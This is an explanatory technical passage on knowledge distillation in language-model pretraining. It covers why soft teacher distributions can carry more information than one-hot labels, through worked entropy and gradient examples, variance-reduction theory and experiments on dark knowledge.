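# Soft teacher distributions and one-hot labels in language-model training: why the soft target can carry more information, and when it helps

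## What soft targets are and how language models train on them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text, called the corpus. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the one token that comes next in the corpus, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable.

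Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, which is already trained and stays fixed. The teacher processes the same text as the student and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. This whole distribution is the soft target. A one-hot target puts probability 1 on a single token and 0 on every other. Despite the names, a teacher can be smaller or worse than its student. Pretraining in which soft targets replace or accompany the corpus tokens is called distilled pretraining.

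Soft targets are attractive because a student model seems to learn more from each token of text when it trains on them. The reason is less obvious than it looks and depends on exactly what the training program computes.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a language model produces one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A logit can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

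p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum is over the vocabulary. Some training recipes first divide the logits by a temperature τ, which flattens the distribution when τ is above 1 and sharpens it when τ is below 1. This section uses τ = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

*Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) gives "I work at" as an example of a prompt with many valid completions, including "hospital", "restaurant" and "gym". If the vocabulary contained only these three words and "school", and a model gave them logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials would be about 4, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

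Suppose also that these four numbers are the true next-token distribution, meaning the frequencies with which the process that produced the text continues the phrase in each way. We can't observe this distribution for real language. A corpus contains only samples from it, and a teacher's output is only an estimate of it.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Information theory measures the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2 the unit is the bit. "Hospital", at probability 0.4, comes with 1.32 bits of surprise, and "school", at 0.1, with 3.32. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise when the events really do occur with those probabilities. For the example it is

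0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits.

Four equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four, and a single certain token would give zero. Entropy is therefore higher at places in a text where the next token is harder to predict.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a model whose probabilities p may be wrong, when the events follow some target distribution t:

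H(t, p) = −Σ_v t(v) log p(v)

If the target is one-hot, every term of the cross-entropy but one is zero, leaving −log p(v), where v is the token that came next. Averaged over a corpus, this is the ordinary pretraining loss. Perplexity is the same quantity exponentiated, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. Lower is better for both. A student that gives all four tokens 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. A student that matches the true probabilities has a cross-entropy of 1.85 bits and a perplexity of about 3.6. No student can do better on average, because the next token is uncertain even when its probabilities are known.

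The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From a teacher distribution q to a student distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] = H(q, p) − H(q),

where H(q) is the teacher's entropy. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. For the ignorant student and a teacher that has the true distribution, it comes to 0.15 bits. This is the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability; the reverse version weights by the student's. According to Yuan, Li and Xu (2026), in *Let the Data Decide*, most large-scale recipes for distilled pretraining use the forward version. Since the teacher is frozen, H(q) is a constant, and minimizing forward KL is the same as minimizing cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution as target.

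### What the student learns from each kind of target

Training works by gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises when that logit rises, so the program nudges each logit the opposite way. (In practice it changes the weights that produce the logits, which also shifts the predictions in other contexts.) The gradient for a softmax takes two lines to derive. Because log p(v) equals z_v minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and the target's probabilities sum to 1, the cross-entropy is

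−Σ_v t(v) z_v + log Σ_u exp(z_u).

The derivative with respect to z_v is p(v) − t(v), the student's probability minus the target. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives this result for soft targets, and it also holds for one-hot targets. The formula assumes natural logarithms; in bits, every entry grows by the same constant factor. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) builds on the consequence that the entries always sum to zero, so pressure to raise some logits comes with equal pressure to lower others.

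Suppose the ignorant student is trained on a text in which "I work at" is followed by "restaurant". The table compares the gradient from that corpus token with the gradients from the full true distribution and from an even mixture of the two.

| Next token | True probability | Student | Gradient from the corpus token "restaurant" | Gradient from the full distribution | Gradient from an even mixture |
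|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 0.4 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| restaurant | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| gym | 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| school | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

A negative entry means that training raises the logit. The corpus token raises the logit for "restaurant" sharply and lowers the other three by equal amounts, so "hospital", which is actually the most likely continuation, is lowered as much as "school", the least likely. From this one token, the student learns that "restaurant" is possible but nothing about how the alternatives compare. The full distribution ranks all four words and provides the size of each correction.

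If "hospital" is the next token in 40% of a context's occurrences, and the other words also appear at their soft-target probabilities, the one-hot gradients average to exactly the values in the soft-target column. For "hospital", that is 0.4 × (−0.75) + 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. But the average can take many occurrences to settle. In ten occurrences, the chance of seeing the four words exactly 4, 3, 2 and 1 times is about 3.5%, and roughly one time in three "school" does not appear at all. Most contexts longer than a few words appear in a corpus only once or never, so the student has to estimate the distribution from similar contexts.

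### The mixed loss

Developers often use both kinds of target together. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the loss at each position is

L = (1 − α) × (corpus-token loss) + α × (soft-target loss).

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the mixed loss in this form, with forward KL as the soft-target loss. α = 0 is ordinary pretraining, and α = 1 is pure distillation, which generally did worse than a mixture in their experiments. Because the gradient is linear in the target, the mixed loss has the same gradient as a loss on a single blended target. At α = 0.5, with "restaurant" as the corpus token, that target is 0.2, 0.65, 0.1 and 0.05, and subtracting it from the student's probabilities gives the last column of the table. The blended target still pushes the probability of "hospital" down, but far less than the corpus token alone does.

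The one-hot part of a mixture can come from the corpus or from a token sampled from the teacher's probabilities. A sampled token may be the only option, since a company that sells access to a model may return only the text the model generates. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the soft target then becomes a one-hot vector on the sampled token, and distillation reduces to ordinary training on the teacher's writing. Papers call both kinds of token a "hard label", but the difference matters a good deal because a corpus token is evidence about the language, while a sampled teacher token is evidence about the teacher.

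### A short history

In 2006 Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles, large collections of models that vote on an answer, into single small models trained on the ensemble's outputs. Jimmy Ba and Caruana used the same idea in 2014 to train shallow networks to mimic deep ones. A year later Hinton and colleagues named the method "distillation" and added the temperature. DistilBERT applied it to a language model in 2019, but Goyal and colleagues note that GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first two generations of Llama were pretrained without it. It came back in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes 2- and 9-billion-parameter models trained on a larger model's distributions instead of one-hot targets, while the 27-billion-parameter model had ordinary pretraining. Meta used the logits of two larger Llama 3.1 models as token-level targets when pretraining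 the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family learned from a teacher. The vocabulary had 262,000 entries, but the student trained on only 256 of them per position, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities, which were then rescaled to sum to 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next generation's pretraining as similar. Yuan and colleagues report that other developers use distillation to restore a model's performance after pruning, which means cutting parts out of a trained network, as in Minitron and Ministral 3.

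The gains from distillation can be large. In a test for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks with ordinary pretraining and 67.7 when distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. This shows that distillation helped but not why, because the comparison holds the student's text fixed without controlling for what the teacher had learned from its own training.

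### Two meanings of "more information"

The usual account is that soft targets are richer than one-hot targets. Hinton and colleagues wrote that high-entropy soft targets provide "much more information per training case" and a gradient that varies much less between cases. Gemma 2's developers also describe "richer gradients". Each phrase combines two claims, and one can be true without the other when the teacher is wrong.

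The soft target always contains more information about the teacher than one token sampled from it, because the full distribution can be used to draw any number of samples but can't be recovered from just one. This is true even when the teacher outputs nonsense.

A soft target describes the language only as accurately as the teacher does. Suppose a somewhat overconfident teacher gives "hospital", "restaurant", "gym" and "school" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A student that copies it perfectly ends up with a KL divergence of 0.05 bits from the true distribution, compared with 0.15 bits for an untrained student. If the teacher instead has the order backwards, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its soft target is just as detailed, but a student that copies it ends up 0.66 bits away, which is worse than no training at all. A corpus token carries less information than a soft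 target, but it is sampled from the true distribution.

So whether a model learns more per token from soft targets than from one-hot labels depends partly on the teacher. Even with the same teacher, the answer can differ from one position in a text to another.

### Why the advantage disappears with unlimited data

Set the teacher's errors aside for a moment and compare only the two ways of learning from it. If the program samples one token from the teacher's distribution q and trains the student on that token, the loss averaged over all possible samples is

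−Σ_v q(v) log p(v) = KL(q ‖ p) + H(q).

The expected loss on tokens sampled from the teacher equals the soft-target loss plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for forward KL. The same student therefore minimizes both losses, and with enough capacity it is a copy of the teacher. Each sampled token is a noisy estimate of the soft target that is correct on average, and the noise averages out with unlimited samples.

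To make distillation more efficient, Zhang and Li replaced the exact soft-target gradient at each position with a random estimate that is correct on average and uses at most 16 tokens of the vocabulary. Perplexity on held-out text was 10.508, compared with 10.505 for exact gradients. However, the noise in their estimate shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, so it is milder than the noise from sampled one-hot targets, which persists however good the student gets.

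With unlimited text and capacity, training on corpus tokens leads the student to the true next-token distribution, while training on soft targets leads it to the teacher's, so distillation can then at best match training on the corpus. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves that the two methods match for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, when the teacher is ideal. The student in the proof has access to only some of the teacher's inputs, so it cannot simply become the teacher, but the true labels and the teacher's predictions still lead it to the same solution. Distillation gets the student there faster, and the benefit grows with the variance of the labels. Transformers are very different from logistic regression and no real teacher is ideal, so we can conclude little about Gemma from this theorem.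 It does show that a soft target need not lead to a better final model just because it contains more numbers.

Any advantage must therefore come from finite data, limited capacity or the course of training. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that, despite the equivalence they show, the two kinds of target can still produce different training paths and different students when data is finite and the student is small. Real pretraining always has finite data and usually a student too small to match its teacher, which leaves four explanations to test. Soft targets may remove the sampling noise in one-hot targets. The relative probabilities of the unlikely answers may themselves contain knowledge. Soft targets may act as regularization, keeping the student from overfitting its training text. They may also give the student indirect access to extra data that the teacher trained on.

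## The view that soft targets remove sampling noise

A corpus token is one random draw from the true next-token distribution, while a good teacher supplies an estimate of the whole distribution. On this view, a soft target is more informative than a one-hot target for the same reason that an accurate opinion poll is more informative than one respondent's answer.

If a token follows a context with probability p, and the context occurs n times in the corpus, the token's observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between that frequency and p. In the running example, "school" follows "I work at" with a probability of 0.1. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 occurrences of the phrase, while an exact soft target gives it in one. For a token with a probability of 0.001, estimating from observed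 frequency with the same relative precision takes 99,900 occurrences.

### The same average with less variance

Menon, Rawat and colleagues built a theory of distillation on this idea in *Why distillation helps* (2020) and revised it in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021). They wrote about classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. In a language model, the input is the context and the label is the next token.

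Take a fixed student, and let ℓ(v, x) be its loss, −log p(v), when token v follows context x. Training aims to lower the expected loss on new text, which statisticians call the risk:

R = E_x [ Σ_v p*(v | x) ℓ(v, x) ]

Here p* is the true next-token distribution. The training program can only approximate R from N sampled contexts x_i and the corpus tokens v_i that follow them. With one-hot targets, the approximation is

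R̂ = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(v_i, x_i).

If the program somehow had the true probabilities, it could use

R̂* = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_v p*(v | x_i) ℓ(v, x_i).

The one-hot estimate and R̂* both have expectation R. The corpus token in context x_i is v with probability p*(v | x_i), so the expected one-hot loss in that context equals the inner sum of R̂*.

Their variances differ, however. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows directly from a textbook identity, the law of total variance:

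Var[ℓ(v, x)] = Var_x( E[ℓ | x] ) + E_x( Var[ℓ | x] )

The first term on the right comes from which contexts happen to be in the sample, and soft targets do not reduce it. The second comes from which token happened to follow each context, and using the true probabilities as targets removes it. R̂* therefore never has a higher variance than R̂. The variances are equal only if, in every context, the student has the same loss on every token that could come next, for example when only one token is possible.

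If a student already gives "hospital", "restaurant", "gym" and "school" their true probabilities, its loss on a single corpus token averages 1.85 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is 1.85 bits every time. The untrained student, which gives each word 0.25, has the same loss whichever word comes next, but its gradient, which determines how the weights change, is still noisy. The gradient entry for "hospital" averages −0.15 across corpus tokens, and its standard deviation is 0.49, more than three times the size of that average.

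To get from lower variance to a better student, Menon and colleagues use a known inequality. With high probability, a student's risk exceeds its training loss by at most an amount on the order of

√( V log(M/δ) / N ) + log(M/δ) / N,

where V is the variance of the losses in the sample, M measures how many different students the training could produce, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A smaller V tightens the bound. This makes better performance on new data plausible without proving it, because a tighter upper limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. *Transformed Teacher Matching* makes a related objection, that Menon and colleagues did not explain why minimizing the less noisy loss should make a classifier more accurate. The objection has less force for language models, where cross-entropy on new text is itself what pretraining is supposed to reduce.

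Menon and colleagues tested the idea on a problem where the true label probabilities are known. Their data came from two clouds of points in ten dimensions, which overlap so much that even the best possible classifier is right only about 79% of the time. They trained one logistic regression on one-hot labels and another on the true probabilities, using 5 to 500 training points and running 100 trials at each size. Training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy when data was scarce, but one-hot labels caught up as the training set grew. The advantage of the true probabilities increased when the researchers moved the clouds closer together, which makes the labels noisier.

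### What the teacher's errors cost

If the teacher's distribution is q and the student's average loss on soft targets is R̃, Menon and colleagues prove that

E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ (1/N) Var[ Σ_v q(v | x) ℓ(v, x) ] + C ( E‖q(x) − p*(x)‖ )²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance and C is a constant that depends on how large the loss can get. The proof splits the mean squared error into a variance and the square of an average error. The variance shrinks as N grows. The average error comes from weighting the losses by q instead of p*, so it can't exceed the distance between the two distributions times the size of the losses. More text removes the first term but leaves the second untouched.

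In the running example, the overconfident teacher gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which have a squared distance of 0.015 from the truth. If the student instead estimates the probabilities from n occurrences of "I work at", the expected squared distance is 0.70/n, which falls to 0.015 at about 47 occurrences. In that context, this teacher is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 47 corpus tokens. The teacher that has the order backwards has a squared distance of 0.20, which is about as accurate as an estimate from between three and four tokens.

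The teacher's error has two sources, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the teacher's output over many possible training sets, and variance is how much that output depends on the particular set used. Menon and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with decision trees, which classify a point through a series of yes-or-no tests. Deeper trees can fit more complicated patterns, but their output varies more with the training set. With 5,000 training points in a checkerboard pattern, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at depth six, and the depth-six teacher also produced the best student.

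According to the 2020 paper, distillation should help when the error from the teacher's bias is smaller than the error the student would make by learning from limited labels. The paper considers a teacher that labels a large pool of unlabeled inputs. Language pretraining is a less favorable case because every context in the corpus already has a label, the next token, so the soft target has to improve on that label or add to it.

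*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, endorses the bias–variance account and interprets the mixed loss in Bayesian terms. The corpus tokens are the data, and the teacher supplies the prior, the belief held before seeing the data. If the student were just a table of counts, a weight of α on the teacher would be equivalent to adding α/(1 − α) imaginary occurrences for every real one, divided among the tokens in the teacher's proportions. A prior normally matters less as data accumulates, but here the imaginary occurrences grow as fast as the real ones. At a fixed α, the teacher's bias therefore remains however much data there is, and the best weight on a biased teacher depends on the amount of text. Fang and colleagues suggest varying the weight from input to input according to how reliable the teacher is.

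### Good probabilities and accurate answers

The bound depends on the quality of the teacher's probabilities, and a model can often pick the right answer while its probabilities are poor. To separate probability quality from accuracy, Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities in the two-cloud problem without changing which cloud was more likely. At the extremes, the distortion turned a probability of 0.7 into 0.95 or into 0.5003. All the teachers had the same accuracy, but students did systematically worse with the distorted probabilities than with the true ones.

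They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained image networks with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers and used each to teach an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate on test images, but beyond 14 layers their log-loss (another name for cross-entropy) and calibration error (the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right) got worse. The best student came from the 14-layer teacher. The larger difference in size between a deep teacher and a shallow student could be a separate cause, but the general trend also held for students with 14 and 20 layers.

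Distillation also helped with label sets closer in size to a language model's vocabulary. On a dataset with about 13,000 product labels, a small student's top suggestion was right 79.1% of the time after training on one-hot labels and 81.3% after distillation. The teacher scored 85.0%. On a dataset with 670,000 labels, distillation raised the student's score from 33.1% to 34.6%, and the teacher scored 39.8%. These gains are consistent with less sampling noise but do not rule out the other explanations.

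For language models, the conflict between accuracy and good probabilities mostly disappears, because perplexity measures how good the probabilities are. Ranking teachers with the same vocabulary by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence from the true distribution. If soft targets helped only by removing sampling noise, the teacher with the lowest perplexity should produce the best student, regardless of the teacher's size.

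### Learning rates for three kinds of label

In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) worked out how quickly a student can learn from three kinds of label. They assume a finite set of S contexts and A possible tokens, with n independent context-token pairs as samples. The student is a table with a separate row for each context. They also assume the teacher's distribution is the true one, so one-hot labels taken from the corpus are equivalent to ones sampled from the teacher.

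They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The overconfident teacher is 0.10 from the truth by this measure. Their rates are minimax, meaning the best that any learning method can guarantee in the worst case. The last column of the table applies these rates to 1,000 contexts and 100 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms.

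| What the student gets with each context | Minimax error | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One token | √(SA/n) | 1 billion |
| One token and its probability | SA/n | 10 million |
| The full distribution | S/n | 100,000 |

With one-hot labels, the student has to estimate every probability by counting, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If each token comes with its own probability, one appearance gives the student that entry of the table exactly, and errors remain only for tokens the student has not seen. With the full distribution, one appearance of a context gives the student the whole row. Errors then remain only for contexts that have not appeared, and the rate at which the error shrinks no longer depends on vocabulary size.

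The middle case can arise when a company lets users see only part of a model's output. An early interface to GPT-3, for example, returned the probability of each token in the generated text. Zhao and Zhu show that multiplying each token's loss by its probability is a natural but mistaken way to use this information. Likely tokens then count twice, once because they appear often and again because of the multiplier, so the student learns probabilities proportional to the squares of the true ones. In the running example, "hospital" would rise from 0.4 to 0.53 and "school" would fall from 0.1 to 0.03. A loss that directly matches log-probabilities avoids the problem.

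These are worst-case rates, and the advantage of soft targets can be much smaller. Zhao and Zhu prove that when one token is nearly certain in every context, the error from one-hot labels also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### The noise floor in gradient descent

Zhao and Zhu ask what a student could learn from its data in principle. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, presented at the ICLR conference, instead analyze stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, each based on a few random examples. For ordinary SGD, standard theory gives a bound of the form

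E‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² + (2η/μ) G.

Here θ_t is the student's weights after t steps, θ* is the best weights, η is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), and μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from θ*. G is the gradient noise, the average squared size of the gradient from a single example at θ*.

The first term shrinks toward zero as training goes on. The second, the neighborhood term, does not depend on t, so the weights can keep jittering around the best solution. One-hot labels cause this jitter. Even when the student's probabilities are exactly right, its gradient entry for "hospital" is −0.6 if the corpus token is "hospital" and +0.4 if it isn't. These values average to zero, but each one still moves the weights. With exact soft targets, the entry is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 every time, so G is zero and the neighborhood term vanishes. The proof also allows learning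 rates up to twice as high.

In a simulation with known probabilities, all of Morad and colleagues' student models approached the minimum loss equally fast at a given learning rate. Only the one trained on exact probabilities reached it, while the others fluctuated above it. So reducing noise directly lowers the loss at which training levels off, but it speeds up progress only if training also takes the larger steps that lower noise allows. Ordinary training can also level off at a lower loss if the learning rate is reduced over time, but this slows progress.

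If the teacher's probabilities contain random errors with variance ν, the neighborhood term returns. One-hot labels contribute noise in proportion to 1/p*(v) for each token v, and noisy soft targets in proportion to ν/p*(v)². The soft targets are therefore certain to be less noisy if ν is smaller than the smallest true probability. The errors can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.32 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.0001. A language model's vocabulary contains many very unlikely tokens, so this condition is hard to meet. But the analysis assumes errors of the same size for every token, whereas a real teacher's errors on very unlikely tokens are probably tiny in absolute terms.

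Morad and colleagues then tried to get better probabilities from Bayesian teachers, which average the predictions of many slightly different versions of a network. In all 12 teacher-student pairs they compared on CIFAR-100, the student was more accurate when its teacher was trained this way. In the most striking case, the teacher's accuracy rose only from 75.41% to 75.67%, but the student's rose from 69.36% to 73.63%. Another method, which needs less computation, converts an already trained network into a Bayesian one. It made every teacher slightly less accurate but still improved 11 of the 12 students.

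Another result from the same experiments fits less well. Morad and colleagues also tested teachers trained with a squared-error loss, which its developers had proposed for getting closer to the true probabilities. All 12 students did worse with these teachers than with ordinary ones. The true probabilities for photographs are unknown, so the experiments can't show whether these teachers' probabilities were less accurate or whether something else about the teachers mattered.

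Morad and colleagues assume that the student can represent the true distribution exactly, which small language models can't do. Xie and colleagues drop this assumption in their theorem on generalized linear models. A student that is too limited to match its teacher still has some gradient noise at its best weights, because its predictions differ from the teacher's by different amounts on different inputs, but soft targets remove the part of the noise that comes from randomness in the labels. Xie and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, this also holds with high probability when the student makes repeated passes over the same data.

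*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a related result for whole sequences of tokens. It analyzes SGD training that uses the true probability of every possible token at each position and cuts off a sequence's gradient once the accumulated KL divergence between teacher and student becomes too large. With this cutoff, SGD matches the theoretical guarantee for maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the training data the highest probability.

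### How far the theorems apply to language models

The sharpest results assume a teacher that is close to the truth or wrong only at random. Zhao and Zhu assume an exact teacher, and Morad and colleagues assume errors that average to zero. Real teachers also make systematic errors. A model that gives common phrases too much probability will do so in thousands of contexts, and training the student on more text can't average that error away.

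Menon and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the teacher and student learn from separate samples, but in pretraining both may learn from the same corpus. If the teacher has memorized a passage, its soft target there puts nearly all its probability on the corpus token and so contains the same sampling noise. Menon and colleagues mention a remedy called cross-fitting, in which the teacher labels only data it did not train on.

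The biggest difference is that a neural network does not keep a separate table row for each context. Zhao and Zhu's setting would fit a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. A large network also learns from similar contexts, such as "she works at", so it does not need 900 copies of any one phrase. Noise from one-hot targets partly averages out across these contexts, so the counting argument overstates how much data a soft target saves. Zhao and Zhu acknowledge that real vocabularies and input sets are too large for their tables. But soft targets can still help when contexts share weights. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, they speed up learning even though all inputs share a single set of weights.

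Reducing noise in the targets also does not change which contexts the student trains on. Fang and colleagues note that these contexts usually come from a reference text, but when generating text, the student has to continue its own output. Early mistakes then lead it into contexts unlike those it trained on, a problem known as exposure bias.

### Predictions about temperature, entropy and weak teachers

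If soft targets help by removing sampling noise, the best distillation temperature is the one that brings the teacher's probabilities closest to the true distribution. An overconfident teacher needs a temperature above 1. At τ = 1.7, the one in the running example would give 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly the true distribution. No temperature can correct the teacher that ranks the tokens in reverse order, because temperature never changes the ranking. A teacher whose probabilities are already accurate should work best at τ = 1.

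Menon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer teacher and a 14-layer student, at temperatures from 1 to 5. The squared error of the teacher's probabilities was lowest at 2, while the student was most accurate at 3. Lower teacher error broadly went with higher student accuracy, especially at the extreme temperatures, but the mismatch means that temperature may also help in some other way. In this account, only the teacher's probabilities need a temperature, because the student's ordinary probabilities should match the true probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' original method applies the same temperature to both models during training.

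The view also predicts that soft targets should help most where entropy is high. The total variance of the one-hot gradient entries in a context is 1 − Σ_v p*(v)², which is 0.70 for "I work at" but about 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99. Xie and colleagues tested the prediction with two sizes of GPT-2 on web text sorted by how uncertain a model was about each next token. At every level of entropy, the distilled student reached the same loss in fewer training steps than the ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest on the text with the highest entropy.

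Finally, a teacher should still be useful for a while even if the student will eventually surpass it. It helps as long as its errors are smaller than those the student would make by learning from the corpus tokens it has seen so far. Even a mediocre teacher can meet this condition early in training or in contexts unlike most of the corpus. For "I work at", the overconfident teacher is about as useful as 47 occurrences of the phrase. Once the student has learned more than that from the phrase and others like it, pure distillation from the same teacher will hold it back.

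## The view that the probabilities of unlikely tokens carry knowledge

Nearly everyone would read a clearly written 2 as a 2, so it has almost no label noise. Its true distribution is close to one-hot, and removing sampling noise should help very little. Hinton's explanation of soft targets applies even in this case.

According to Hinton and colleagues, a trained classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers reveal how it generalizes, because some are much larger than others even when all are tiny. A classifier has a very small chance of mistaking an image of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. A one-hot target loses this information because it is the same for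 every 2. Hinton called this information "dark knowledge", although the phrase does not appear in their 2015 paper.

Such small probabilities have almost no effect on ordinary training. If the student gives 3 and 7 a probability of 0.001 each, the gradient entries (student minus target) are 0.000999 and 0.000999999, so a thousandfold difference between the teacher's probabilities makes the entries differ by only about 0.1%. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature, which replaces each ratio r between two probabilities with r^(1/τ). At τ = 5, the ratio of 1,000 becomes about 4. Leaving out the other seven digits, the teacher's probabilities for 2, 3 and 7 become 0.927, 0.058 and 0.015, which are large enough to affect the student.

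*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) illustrates the effect with CIFAR-100, whose categories fall into 20 groups of five. The teacher's average outputs showed no pattern at a low temperature, but at a suitable temperature, categories in the same group as the correct one visibly got more probability.

### Hinton's digit and speech experiments

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their teacher was a large network trained with strong regularization on images shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's outputs at τ = 20, although its own training images were not shifted. Label noise is too rare in MNIST to explain much of this gain. But the smaller network had no other regularization,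 so the soft targets may have helped partly by regularizing it.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, but the soft targets for the other digits still included a probability for 3. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of 3s, so it recognized 87% of the 3s without having seen one in training. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for 3, the constant the network adds to that class's logit, was too low. After the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 to give the best test results, which makes the final figure optimistic. But a single constant can't describe the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned the shape from the probabilities of 3 in its targets for other digits.

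In a more extreme version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but this fell to 13.2% after a similar correction.

The speech experiment was much larger. The model had 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of audio to one of 14,000 speech-sound labels.

| Training data | Target | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
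| All, about 700 million examples | One-hot | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3%, about 20 million examples | One-hot | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3%, about 20 million examples | Soft | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With 3% of the data, soft targets recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost by discarding the rest. With one-hot targets, the researchers had to stop training early because test accuracy fell sharply after its peak. The student trained on soft targets settled at 57% without early stopping. The teacher had trained on all of the data, though, so its outputs gave the student indirect access to the other 97%. Less noise and less overfitting could also have contributed, which makes this experiment weaker evidence for dark knowledge than the experiment with the missing 3s.

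### Separating structure from entropy

Soft labels might help just because they are spread out, as in label smoothing, which moves a little probability evenly onto all the wrong answers. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested whether it matters which answers get the probability in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*. Dataset distillation tries to shrink a training set to a few examples per class while losing as little accuracy as possible. Qin and colleagues used a trained network to label randomly chosen real images. With ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a student reached 3.9% accuracy with one-hot labels and 23.9% with soft ones.

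Qin and colleagues then ranked the classes in each soft label by probability and swapped one class's probability with that of the last class. A swap doesn't change the label's entropy, because it only reorders the probabilities. Swapping highly ranked classes hurt the student badly, so it matters which class gets which probability, as well as how spread out the probabilities are. Swapping lower-ranked classes made little difference, and they concluded that those entries are noise. That conclusion may be too strong, since swapping two tiny probabilities barely changes the loss whether or not they contain knowledge.

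When the student had very little data, the best labels came from teachers early in their training. With one image for each of 200 classes, the best teacher had made only 11 passes through its training data. Its top guess for one picture of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%. With ten images per class, the best teacher had made about 50 passes and identified the dog correctly. One possible reason is that a student with 200 images can learn only coarse resemblances, such as which classes are large brown animals.

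Teachers from early in training also give higher-entropy labels, so Qin and colleagues tried many combinations of teacher training time and temperature with ten images per class. Raising the temperature helped, but the same teacher remained the best. The later teachers' labels must therefore have had another problem besides being too sharp.

In another experiment, similar to the one with the missing 3s, they removed all images of a class but kept its probabilities in the labels of other images, and accuracy on that class fell only a little. When they instead kept the images and set the class's probability to zero in every other image's label, accuracy fell drastically, to 0% with one image per class. Part of that drop may come from a bias like the one Hinton and colleagues corrected, because the zeros lower the predicted probability of one class while the other classes keep their share of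 soft probability.

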